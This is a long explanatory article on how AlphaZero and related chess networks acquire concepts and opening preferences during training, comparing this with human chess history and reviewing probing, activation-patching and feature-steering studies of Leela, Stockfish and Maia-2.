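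According to the preprint by McGrath and colleagues, material begins to affect AlphaZero's evaluation of positions after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000. Space begins to matter late and its effect remains weak, while imbalance has almost no effect.

The journal version, which adds confidence intervals from three training runs, finds the first signs of these concepts earlier than the other version does. The weights for material and space already differ from zero at 2k steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility do so only after 8k and become large only from 32k. Most of the disagreement between the versions is about how large a weight must be to count. With 100,000 positions, even a tiny weight can be statistically distinguishable from zero, which may be why space is among the first concepts in one version and a late, weak one in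 the other. In both versions, material becomes important before king safety and mobility. The journal version places most of the learning about material between 10k and 30k steps.

Imbalance has a very small weight at 32k training steps, and that weight soon returns to about zero. This fits the earlier finding that probes can't recover imbalance from the network's last layer.

Material later loses some of its early lead. Its weight levels off, as Doggers describes, and then declines while mobility and king safety gain weight. ChessBase, the company behind the archive of human games, calls this development "surprisingly human-like", since beginners also start by counting pieces and only later learn other ways to judge a position.

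The order may have a simpler explanation, which would apply to people and programs alike. In the first self-play games, both sides move almost at random. An extra queen helps even a very weak player to win, but an exposed king does little harm until the opponent is good enough to attack it, so the results of early games contain hardly any evidence that king safety matters. If so, the order reflects what weak players can exploit more than any similarity between the network and a human mind.

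Concepts may also begin to affect the value in a different order from the one in which the network represents them. In Hammersborg and Strümke's probes of Leela, for example, check came before threats to the queens. A check is often over in one move and may have little to do with who wins, but it restricts which moves are legal, so it could be useful for the policy prior long before it is useful for the value.

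### Why the weights are hard to interpret

The six concepts overlap. A player with an extra rook is ahead in material and usually also in mobility, since the rook attacks more squares. If the two scores were identical in every position, a weight of 0.6 for material and 0 for mobility would give the same predictions as 0.3 for each, and the data could not distinguish between them. Real scores are not identical, but the more strongly they correlate, the less certain the split between their weights becomes. In an ordinary linear regression with two concepts, a correlation of 0.9 makes the variance of each estimated weight about five times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated (1 / (1 − 0.9²)).

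More positions would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not correct for concepts missing from the list. For example, the six scores don't include a lead in development, which means having more pieces off their starting squares and ready to attack or defend. Such a lead tends to raise mobility, so if the network values development, the weight for mobility will include part of that value and be too high.

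The same problem affects the decline in material's weight. The network may have come to value extra pieces less, or it may have learned to recognise the compensation that players often get for a sacrifice, such as an attack or a strong passed pawn. The six scores capture this compensation only partly, so the regression could give material a lower weight even if the network still valued an extra rook as much as before, with everything else equal.

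The weights also depend on how confident the network's evaluations are. If all its values move away from 0 towards −1 or 1, every weight grows, even when the relative importance of the concepts stays the same. A rise in the weight of king safety is therefore weak evidence by itself that king safety became more important. The fact that it rose while the weight of material fell is stronger evidence, because growing confidence would have increased both.

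### Kramnik's reading of the games

McGrath and colleagues also had Kramnik compare the checkpoints by their play, before he had seen the study's other results. They took four checkpoints from one training run, at 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k steps, and generated 100 games for each consecutive pair.

The 32k version beat the 16k version in all 100 games. Kramnik thought the 16k version had a "crude understanding of material value". In complicated positions it misjudged what the pieces were worth, made bad exchanges and lost because it had too few pieces left. The 32k version had a solid grasp of material and could exploit these mistakes.

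The 64k version won 79 games against the 32k version, drew 20 and lost 1. Kramnik thought the main difference was in king safety, especially in positions where the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The 32k version could underestimate its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and it overestimated its own attacks, which left it in losing positions. He also thought the 64k version seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

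King safety mattered again in the last match, where the 128k checkpoint was much better than the 64k checkpoint at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice that the 64k checkpoint had made for an attack, defended well, kept the extra material and won. Kramnik saw less difference between the two in positional play and in endgames. The journal version of the paper gives the result as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the 128k checkpoint, which adds up to 80 games instead of 100. If the number of draws should be 40, the total is correct and the 128k checkpoint scored 72%, close to its score against the 64k checkpoint in larger matches.

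Kramnik's order, with material first and king safety after it, agrees with the regression. The regression fits a formula to the network's values, while Kramnik, a former world champion, gave his opinion of complete games. Because the methods are so different, their agreement is some evidence for the order. It is not a strict test, because Kramnik was free to describe whatever he noticed, and material and king safety are among the first things any strong player would mention when explaining why a weaker player lost. He did not single out mobility, although its weight also rises sharply from 32k steps. A stricter test would have asked several grandmasters to rate the same list of skills after seeing the games in random order, without telling them which checkpoints had played.

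### Tactical and positional openings

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skills before positional ones. The preprint describes an attempt to check this. McGrath and colleagues made the checkpoints play from ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, with 1,000 games for each set. The tactical openings included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, which often lead to sharp attacks by both sides. Among the positional ones were the Berlin Defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined, where the play is usually slower. These were the stronger version's leads in Elo points:

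| Match | Tactical openings | Positional openings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64k against 32k | 365 | 343 | 22 |
| 128k against 64k | 152 | 123 | 29 |

Turning the Elo formula around gives the lead D for an average score of s per game:

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

In the 100-game match that Kramnik read between the 64k and 32k versions, the winner had 79 wins and 20 draws, so s = 0.79 + 0.10 = 0.89. Its lead was therefore 400 × log₁₀(0.89 / 0.11), or about 363 Elo points, much the same as in the larger matches.

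A lead of 365 Elo points corresponds to a score of 89.1%, and a lead of 343 to 87.8%. The 64k version thus scored only about 13 more points per 1,000 games in the tactical openings. In the second match, the scores were 70.6% and 67.0%, a difference of about 36 points per 1,000 games.

Chance could easily produce the first difference. If the games were independent and about a fifth of them were draws, as in the match Kramnik read, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly 33 Elo points, more than the 22 observed. For the second match, the margin would be about 24 points if 40% of the games were draws, so the difference of 29 would just exceed it. But games that start from the same opening tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them provide less evidence than 1,000 independent games. Each set also had only ten openings, and a different ten might have given a smaller difference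 or reversed it.

Draws compress Elo leads, so a change in the draw rate could also change the lead when the gap in skill stays the same. In an example from the Stockfish project's FAQ, an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 has a lead of only about 60 Elo points. If the same engines drew 50 games and kept the same ratio of wins to losses, the lead would be about 149. The project's developers note that the choice of openings can change an Elo difference for this reason. The Berlin Defence is known for draws, and Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero's policy prior favours one of its main lines, which leads to drawish positions. The positional openings may therefore have reduced the stronger version's lead just by producing more draws.

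Even a reliable difference would not establish which skill came first. If AlphaZero learned tactics first and positional play later, it should improve more in the tactical openings at first and catch up in the positional openings afterwards. But the difference is slightly larger in the second match, and there was no match beyond 128k steps to show whether positional play caught up later. Progress in the earliest stage can't be compared between openings, because a score of 100% has no finite Elo equivalent. McGrath and colleagues treat the result as circumstantial evidence and call for further work on the order in which AlphaZero acquires these skills.

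Their explanation for the faster tactical progress is that training makes the search deeper. It relies on the entropy of the policy prior, a measure of how evenly the prior spreads its probability over the legal moves:

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the probability of move a. Tomašev and colleagues convert this into a number of candidate moves by taking e to the power H (with natural logarithms). If the prior gives three moves a probability of one third each, the result is exactly 3. An untrained network spreads its probability over nearly all the legal moves, so its entropy is high. As it learns to dismiss bad moves, the entropy falls and the search can concentrate on fewer lines.

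Considering fewer moves at each turn could let AlphaZero search much further ahead with the 800 simulations it runs for each self-play move. Roughly, if 20 moves were equally likely at every turn, 800 simulations could cover all 400 sequences of two plies but not the 8,000 sequences of three. With only three candidate moves at every turn, they could cover all 729 sequences of six plies.

Seeing six plies ahead instead of two helps a lot in tactical positions, where a single forcing sequence may decide the game. It helps less with a weak pawn or a badly placed knight, whose effects may not appear for another 20 moves. Part of AlphaZero's early tactical progress may therefore come from a better-directed search, even if the network's knowledge of tactics and positional play improves at the same rate. Playing the same checkpoints against each other with the search switched off would test this.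 If the tactical advantage disappeared, the search was probably the cause.

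## AlphaZero's opening choices compared with five centuries of human play

McGrath and colleagues compared the openings AlphaZero's network preferred at each stage of training with the openings people have played since the 15th century. A player's choice of opening depends partly on how much they value material, space, mobility and king safety, so changes in opening play are a rough record of how people's understanding of chess changed. Human chess history has happened only once, but researchers can train AlphaZero repeatedly and see whether its play develops the same way each time.

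### The human games and AlphaZero's priors

The human games again came from ChessBase. The earliest was played in Valencia in 1475. McGrath and colleagues used all 135 games available from 1400 to 1800, 1,175 from 1800 to 1850, and 9,615 from 1850 to 1900. From 1900 onward they used about 10,000 games per decade. For the decades before 1970 they sampled at random from games of at least 20 moves, and for later decades they took the games of the highest-rated players.

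The AlphaZero data came from the policy prior at successive checkpoints of three training runs. Each run had a different seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, including the network's starting parameters. A fourth run provided additional data for one opening, the Ruy Lopez. White has 20 legal first moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights.

### Measuring variety in bits

To compare the variety of first moves, McGrath and colleagues again used entropy, this time with logarithms to base 2, which gives a result in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An untrained network gives each of the 20 first moves a probability of about 1/20, so

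H = −20 × (1/20) × log₂(1/20) = log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits

Raising 2 to the power H turns the entropy back into a number of equally likely moves.

| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three seeds | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0, 8.1 |

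Human play became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's prior became less varied during training. Nearly all the early recorded games begin with 1.e4. An entropy of 0.33 bits would result if 94% of games began with 1.e4 and the rest with one other move. In the early 20th century 1.d4 became slightly more popular than 1.e4, and later players increasingly chose 1.c4 and 1.Nf3, which commit White to less. Andrei Kapishnikov, one of the study's lead authors, told ChessBase that with AlphaZero "the picture is flipped", because it starts by trying everything and only later learns which moves are bad.

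The two entropies moved in opposite directions partly because of where they started. AlphaZero started at about 4.32 bits, the highest entropy possible with 20 moves, so any preference it developed had to lower its entropy. The human figure started close to zero and had little room to fall.

AlphaZero's prior also favours a small share of the legal moves after the first move. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, the variety in the first 20 plies of a trained network's prior is equivalent to about 2.6 trillion equally likely sequences, compared with about 10²⁸ if every legal move were equally likely. That works out at about four plausible moves per ply out of roughly 26 legal ones.

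### The discovery of standard openings

Most of the change in AlphaZero's opening choices happened early in training. Its prior over first moves stayed roughly uniform for the first 25k training steps. Then 1.e4 and 1.d4 quickly gained probability, and 1.e4 became an established choice within about 10k steps, or 1% of the training run. According to McGrath and colleagues, recognisable opening preferences developed between 25k and 60k steps, just after the network had learned most of what it would learn about material.

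In the same period, AlphaZero's prior began to favour both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 after 1.e4 e5, but 2.d4 lost its share almost as quickly as it had gained it. Human players also prefer 2.Nf3, which brings out a knight and attacks the pawn on e5. The usual objection to 2.d4 is that after 2...exd4 3.Qxd4 Nc6, White has to move the queen again, while Black has developed a knight.

The other example is Black's reply to 1.e4. Four replies, 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6, begin popular human openings. They are 4 of Black's 20 legal moves, so the untrained network gave them a combined probability of 20%. By the end of the period, this had risen to 80%.

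McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had by then formed the concepts it needed to recognise a good opening. For example, they say 1.e4 is tangibly better than 1.f3 only once a program can roughly value the pieces. This is plausible, since a slightly better first move will rarely affect the result if both players go on to lose pieces for nothing. The evidence is that the concepts and the opening preferences developed at about the same time, but this would also happen if both followed from stronger play.

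The prior over opening moves stayed uniform until 25,000 steps into training, by which point the program had updated the self-play network 25 times. The million positions from random games that training began with can't explain the delay, because at 4,096 positions per step the program had gone through that many in fewer than 250 steps. McGrath and colleagues expect that updating the self-play network more or less often would have changed when the prior stopped being uniform.

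Whether the change was "rapid" also depends on the measure. If this run produced games at the same rate as DeepMind's original one, AlphaZero had played about 1.6 million games before its prior began to favour standard openings, and it played another 2.2 million by step 60k. The whole human sample contains fewer than 150,000 games.

The moves AlphaZero chose after searching in its training games also provide evidence. Silver and colleagues took the 12 most popular human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and found that AlphaZero played all of them frequently during training. The original AlphaZero therefore rediscovered much of human opening theory without seeing a human game. Because the list included only openings popular with humans, the comparison could not reveal openings that AlphaZero played often and people had neglected. Some of McGrath and colleagues'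 more detailed charts have a similar limitation, since they include only moves that at least one human player had made.

### The Ruy Lopez and the Berlin Defence

The Ruy Lopez, named after a 16th-century Spanish priest, begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black's most common reply is 3...a6, which forces White to retreat the bishop or exchange it for the knight. The Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, instead attacks White's pawn on e4.

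Leading players used the Berlin in the 19th century. Johannes Zukertort played it eight times in the first official world championship match, in 1886. But players came to think of it as passive, and it was rare at the top level for most of the 20th century. One reason was an endgame that can arise when White castles on move 4, Black takes the pawn on e4, and White replies 5.d4. By move 8, the queens have been exchanged, Black has two pawns on the c-file, and Black can no longer castle.

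Kramnik recalls in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that chess engines in the 1990s rated White's advantage in the Berlin endgame at about one pawn. He disagreed, because he thought Black's only real problems were the king's lost right to castle and the difficulty of connecting the rooks. He also considered the opening a good choice against Kasparov's style. In their world championship match in 2000, he reached the endgame four times with Black and drew every time. Kasparov won no games in the match and lost the title. The Berlin then became fashionable, and in 2013 it featured in four games of the championship match between Viswanathan Anand and Magnus Carlsen. Engines now judge most of the resulting positions to be equal.

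McGrath and colleagues looked at what AlphaZero's prior recommended for Black after 3.Bb5 at the end of four training runs. The last column is the average of the four.

| Black's move | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% | 48.7% |
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% | 45.4% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

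Two runs developed a strong preference for the Berlin and the other two for 3...a6. Four runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome would occur, but they show that both can. McGrath and colleagues take the split as support for the modern human view that neither move is clearly better.

AlphaZero's training may explain why each network strongly favours one of two nearly equal moves. The search and the prior reinforce each other, so a move with a tiny advantage in value, even by chance, can gain a little probability in each round, and these gains add up over hundreds of thousands of steps. The program also plays more games with the favoured move and may learn to handle the resulting positions better, which would raise the move's estimated value further.

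*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reported that AlphaZero had "a strong preference" for the Berlin and compared this to the human consensus that the defence is solid. Given the split between seeds, the same experiment with another seed might have found a strong preference for 3...a6. The network in that paper also favoured a different Berlin line from Kramnik's. Its most likely continuation was 4.0-0 Nxe4 5.Re1 Nd6 6.Nxe5 Nxe5 7.Bf1 Be7 8.Rxe5 0-0 9.d4 Bf6 10.Re1 Re8, which leads to a balanced position that occurred in the 1886 championship match.

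The difference between training runs also weakens a claim about speed. The preprint by McGrath and colleagues contrasts the long time people took to appreciate the Berlin with AlphaZero's quick preference for it. In the run they plotted, the prior swung to the Berlin after about 100k steps. But the two runs that chose 3...a6 still gave the Berlin a prior of less than 8% after a million steps, so by the same measure they never developed a preference for it. A low prior means that the network predicts few search visits for a move, not necessarily that it evaluates the move as bad. The value each network assigns to the position after 3...Nf6 would be a better guide to its evaluation of the Berlin.

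Even the timing, at 100k training steps, may partly reflect the training schedule, because the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a tenth of its previous level at that point. Smaller updates can let a network settle on finer distinctions. A training run with a different schedule could test whether the two events coincided by chance.

### Problems with the comparison

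If the 135 games from before 1800 were a random selection of all games played then, the margin of error on the 0.33 bits would be around 0.15, far too small to explain the rise to 1.87. Selection bias is a more serious problem than sample size. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) reports that people recorded and kept only interesting games before the 1950s. Since 1.e4 often leads to open positions and early attacks, it may be overrepresented among those games. The same study found that the popularity of the main first moves fluctuated between 1900 and 1960 and then became fairly stable, so human play has not widened at a steady rate.

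The human figures also describe a population, while each AlphaZero figure describes one network. If half of all players always opened with 1.e4 and the other half always with 1.d4, the population would have an entropy of 1 bit even though no individual ever varied. AlphaZero's Ruy Lopez results show the same effect: the average of the four runs is split almost evenly between the Berlin and 3...a6, although each network has a clear favourite. A fairer comparison would compare many networks with many players, or one network with one player's career.

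Professionals can also gain from varying their openings to surprise opponents who have prepared for something else, and Kramnik chose the Berlin with Kasparov in mind. AlphaZero has no such reason to vary its openings in self-play, where its only opponent is itself. Some of the growth in human variety may therefore reflect professional preparation more than new beliefs about which moves are good.

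AlphaZero's final entropy of about 2.9 bits is partly due to the randomness that the researchers added to self-play. This randomness kept some poor first moves in the training data, so the network learned to give every move at least a little probability. A prior split equally among four good moves has an entropy of 2 bits. If the other 16 moves each get 1%, and the four good moves equally share the remaining 84%, the entropy rises to 2.95 bits. The added randomness alone could therefore explain why AlphaZero's first moves appear more varied than those of modern grandmasters. Without it, AlphaZero is nearly deterministic and would open most games the same way.

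McGrath and colleagues also caution against reading much into the prior's shift towards 1.d4 late in training, because the network learned from quick games with added randomness. The evidence is too weak to support a parallel with the rise of 1.d4 among human players.

Finally, the prior can differ from the move AlphaZero plays after searching. Training pulls the prior towards the search's choices, so the two should usually be close late in training. They may differ more between 25k and 60k steps, when both were changing quickly and the prior still lagged behind the search. The charts for that period show when the network learned to suggest standard openings, and AlphaZero may have started playing them somewhat earlier.

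### Does chess knowledge have a natural order?

Nenad Tomašev, a co-author of the study, told Doggers that he had wondered whether chess theory would develop the same way if history were restarted. He described AlphaZero as a "Petri dish" for this question. He said the training runs had much in common but sometimes diverged and ended up with different openings.

The journal version of the study proposes a "natural sequence" in which the network first learns what pieces are worth, then acquires basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refines it over hundreds of thousands of training steps. It also concludes from the Ruy Lopez that there are "multiple paths to chess mastery". These claims are compatible. A program that misjudges the value of a rook will lose many games, so every training run is under strong pressure to correct that mistake early. The choice between 3...a6 and 3...Nf6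 affects results so little that chance can determine which move a run comes to prefer.

It is harder to tell whether the broad sequence comes from chess or from the way AlphaZero learns. All the runs used the same network design, search and settings, and began with random play. Their agreement shows that the sequence does not depend on the random seed, but a program that learned by another method might follow a different sequence.

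The record of human games is of little help because it begins too late. Players in 1475 surely already knew that losing a rook for nothing was bad, so the record contains nothing comparable to AlphaZero's first 25k training steps. Players also learned from one another, so five centuries of chess are closer to a single training run than to thousands of independent ones.

The games of individual beginners would be a closer match to AlphaZero's training, and online chess sites store many of them. If new players' first moves became less varied as their ratings rose, the difference between AlphaZero and people would mostly come from comparing a learner with a community of experts. The test would still be imperfect, because many beginners learn 1.e4 from a teacher or a book before they have played enough games to discover it for themselves.

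## Whether game networks use the concepts that probes find

The probes and regressions that McGrath and colleagues fitted can't show whether AlphaZero's network relies on a concept such as king safety. Researchers can get better evidence by testing a network in situations where it needs the concept, or by changing its training or activations. Most have had to run these experiments on other game programs, because AlphaZero's network hasn't been released.

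### Behavioural tests in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two opposite edges wins. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* tested a program that had learned the game on a 9×9 board by AlphaZero's method. The study covers nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces that don't touch but have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

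Besides fitting probes, the researchers built boards where the program had to use a particular concept to win. On a bridge board, the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two cells, and the program loses unless it replies in the other. They made 100 boards for each concept and tested the program at 21 checkpoints. By the end of training, it could win with every concept that helps a player connect pieces.

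The result was different for dead cells, which can't affect the outcome whichever player fills them. Playing in one wastes a turn, but the trained program still did so in 25% of the tests, and the concept was also harder to detect with probes. The researchers suggest that training a program only to win doesn't discourage such moves, because a wasted turn doesn't change the result once the game is decided. This kind of training might therefore do little to teach a program a concept, even one that people find useful and can prove correct.

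The program began to pass the tests when it used search before the probes began to improve. The researchers conclude that the program first discovers a concept through search, and training then transfers it to the network. If chess works the same way, AlphaZero may have been protecting its king before step 32k, when king safety becomes important in the network's own evaluations.

The study did not check whether the program misplays the same boards where a probe fails to find the concept. Each winning test requires the program to stop an opponent who is about to connect, so a general tendency to block might be enough to pass.

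### Training Stockfish without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied Stockfish 14.1, which contained both a neural network and the older handwritten evaluation. They ran both on 100,000 positions and calculated a Shapley value for each handwritten term. The Shapley value is the average increase in r² from adding the term to a regression, over all combinations of the other terms. King safety had a value of 0.086 for the handwritten score and 0.019 for the network's evaluation. Material had the highest value for both, at 0.573 and 0.412.

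The paper is inconsistent about how well the handwritten terms explain the network overall. It reports that they explain less than half of the variation, but their Shapley values, which should add up to the share explained, total about 0.75.

Despite the low figure for king safety, Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has found a better way to evaluate it, which Stockfish's handwritten term doesn't capture. They examined positions in which the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. Stockfish's term often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network judged the attack more realistically. The same may be true of AlphaZero, since McGrath and colleagues used an earlier version of that term.

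In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson directly tested how much a concept contributes to playing strength. They retrained Stockfish's network several times, each time leaving out every position that contained a particular concept. Each retrained network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions.

| Positions left out of training | Loss in Elo points |
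|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson invented the last concept as one that shouldn't matter, and leaving it out made no significant difference. Probes could read the bishop and knight concepts from the normal network almost equally well, but the bishop pair was worth about twice as much in Elo, a difference that ranking the concepts by probe accuracy would not have shown.

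Across the six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe correlated with the loss in Elo at 0.69. With so few concepts, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The fall in a probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural network probes. Subtracting the accuracy for an untrained network, one of the controls in the AlphaZero study, did not help (0.64 for linear probes). That control can show that training made a concept more readable, but it seems to be a poor guide to the concept's importance.

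Leaving out positions removes anything else the network could have learned from them, so some of the lost Elo may have little to do with the concept. The experiment also can't show whether the normal network relies on the activations that the probe reads.

### Concepts in Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues probed a chess transformer with 270 million parameters and found that human concepts were easier to read from its early layers than from its deep ones. The model's rating is about 2750 in ordinary chess, but it drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the back rank. Memorised openings are useless there, though a knight outpost or an open file is still an advantage.

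Lomasov and colleagues tested whether the concepts also depended on memorised patterns. They selected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts, and had players rated above 2200 label them. The ordinary positions came from a published test suite. The table shows the accuracy of their best probing method, in per cent.

| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
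|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

The paper describes the drop from ordinary chess to Chess960 as 10–20%, but its results for three probing methods show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. With only 40 examples of each concept, the margin of error on a single Chess960 figure is probably 8 points or more, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. The shortage of examples may also explain why probes trained only on Chess960 often did no better.

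In Chess960, the network plays far worse, but probes can still read most of the information about outposts and open files. The network may fail to use that information, or it may lack something else that good play requires. Lomasov and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

### Activation patching in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did alter activations, in a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, run without its search. This network is a transformer, unlike AlphaZero's, and has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Parts called attention heads copy information between squares at any distance.

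One of their positions has a single winning move for White, a knight move to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on the rook move that comes two plies later. They used a method called activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the position and recorded the probability it gave to the knight move.
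2. They made a small change on h6, after which the knight move was no longer good, and ran the network again, storing its activations.
3. They returned to the original position and ran the network a third time. At one square in one layer, they replaced the activations with those stored from the changed position, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

If the knight move's probability falls sharply, the network needed the information that the replacement removed. Repeating the third step for every square and layer shows where that information is.

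In the early layers, replacing the activations on h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, g6 had the largest effect, also as expected, because the knight lands there and Leela calculates a move's probability from the activations on its starting and destination squares. But in the middle layers, h4 had the largest effect, even though its input is identical in both positions and the rook doesn't arrive there until the third ply.

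The same pattern appeared on average across 22,500 puzzles. The researchers measured each effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third ply lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, apart from that one, the changed square and the destination of the first ply, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

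Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often copies information from the third ply's destination to the first ply's. The head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together. A simple probe predicted the third ply's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

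This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe alone provides, because it shows that in at least some positions Leela's choice of move depends on information about its own later move. Probes can detect a threat of mate in one in AlphaZero's network, but that shows only that the network contains the information.

The researchers chose puzzles that Leela solved and a much weaker network did not, so how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games is unknown. Many of these puzzles involve sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the chosen puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

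#### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the destination square of the fifth ply affected the first move in most types of five-ply puzzle. For the seventh ply, probes were not very accurate but still did better than on an untrained network, which suggests that Leela's look-ahead ends at about that point. Patching the destination squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, although probes could predict them.

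Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the destination square of the third ply in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that the network compares alternative lines as well as following a single one. Cruz notes that the results can't show whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

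#### Smaller units of chess knowledge

Unlike a future rook move, which is specific to one position, king safety is a general idea. Sparse autoencoders can find general patterns without researchers choosing them in advance. They rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) used them to compare pairs of game continuations, but mostly interpreted the features by inspection.

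*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* used a related method on a newer Leela network and then altered the features it found. In one position, White can checkmate with Qxh7, supported by a bishop on d3. Without search, Leela gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank. When the researchers activated it on h7, as if Black's rook defended the pawn there, the probability of Qxh7 fell to 9.3%. Blocking the information that three other features carry from the bishop's square to h7 lowered the probability less, to 23.4%, apparently because several layers hold similar information.

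Both changes affected the move in the direction a chess player would expect. But removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised Leela's probability for Qxh7 to 91.7%.

### When a network has the information and still plays badly

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the Leela network used by Jenner and colleagues gets wrong. They passed each layer's activations directly to the stage that produces the move probabilities, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final layer.

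They collected 8,648 such puzzles and repeated the patching experiments. Information about the third ply still affected the probability of the correct move, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen one in 97% of cases.

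Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned to favor safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. They tested this with the same Stockfish 8 terms that McGrath and colleagues had used. For each term, they calculated a change to the activations that would make the network favor moves that improve the score, and tried applying it in both directions.

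The best results came from reducing the influence of the opponent's threats in one of the network's last layers, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, this change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

The experiment shows that Leela's moves depend on activations related to Stockfish's threats term, but not that Leela calculates the term itself. The researchers chose the direction of the change by its effect on the moves, and any change that made the network play more aggressively might have recovered some of the puzzles.

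Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found an even wider gap between the information in a network and the moves it plays. They studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes. They chose positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones, then changed only the rating.

Linear probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. The probe results alone could not have distinguished weak play from strong play, even though the share of best moves rose from 14.4% at ratings below 1200 to 89.4% at ratings between 1800 and 1999.

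Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions not used in training. The activations therefore contained enough information to choose good moves, even when the network was imitating a beginner. However, the new layer was trained on the correct answers, so it may use that information differently from the original network.

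In a second test, the researchers strengthened features related to the concepts and left the last layer unchanged. The share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features. This is better evidence that the original network can use the concepts, because it chose the moves itself.

### What carries over to AlphaZero

Leela is the most similar of these chess networks to AlphaZero. Both learned from the results of self-play and search, which trained them to predict what a search would find. AlphaZero's network therefore plausibly looks ahead too, and the probes for mate threats and the errors over queen exchanges also suggest this. The mechanism would have to be different, because AlphaZero has no attention heads and each of its convolutions can move information by only one square. Activation patching would still be possible, since AlphaZero also has separate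 activations for every square.

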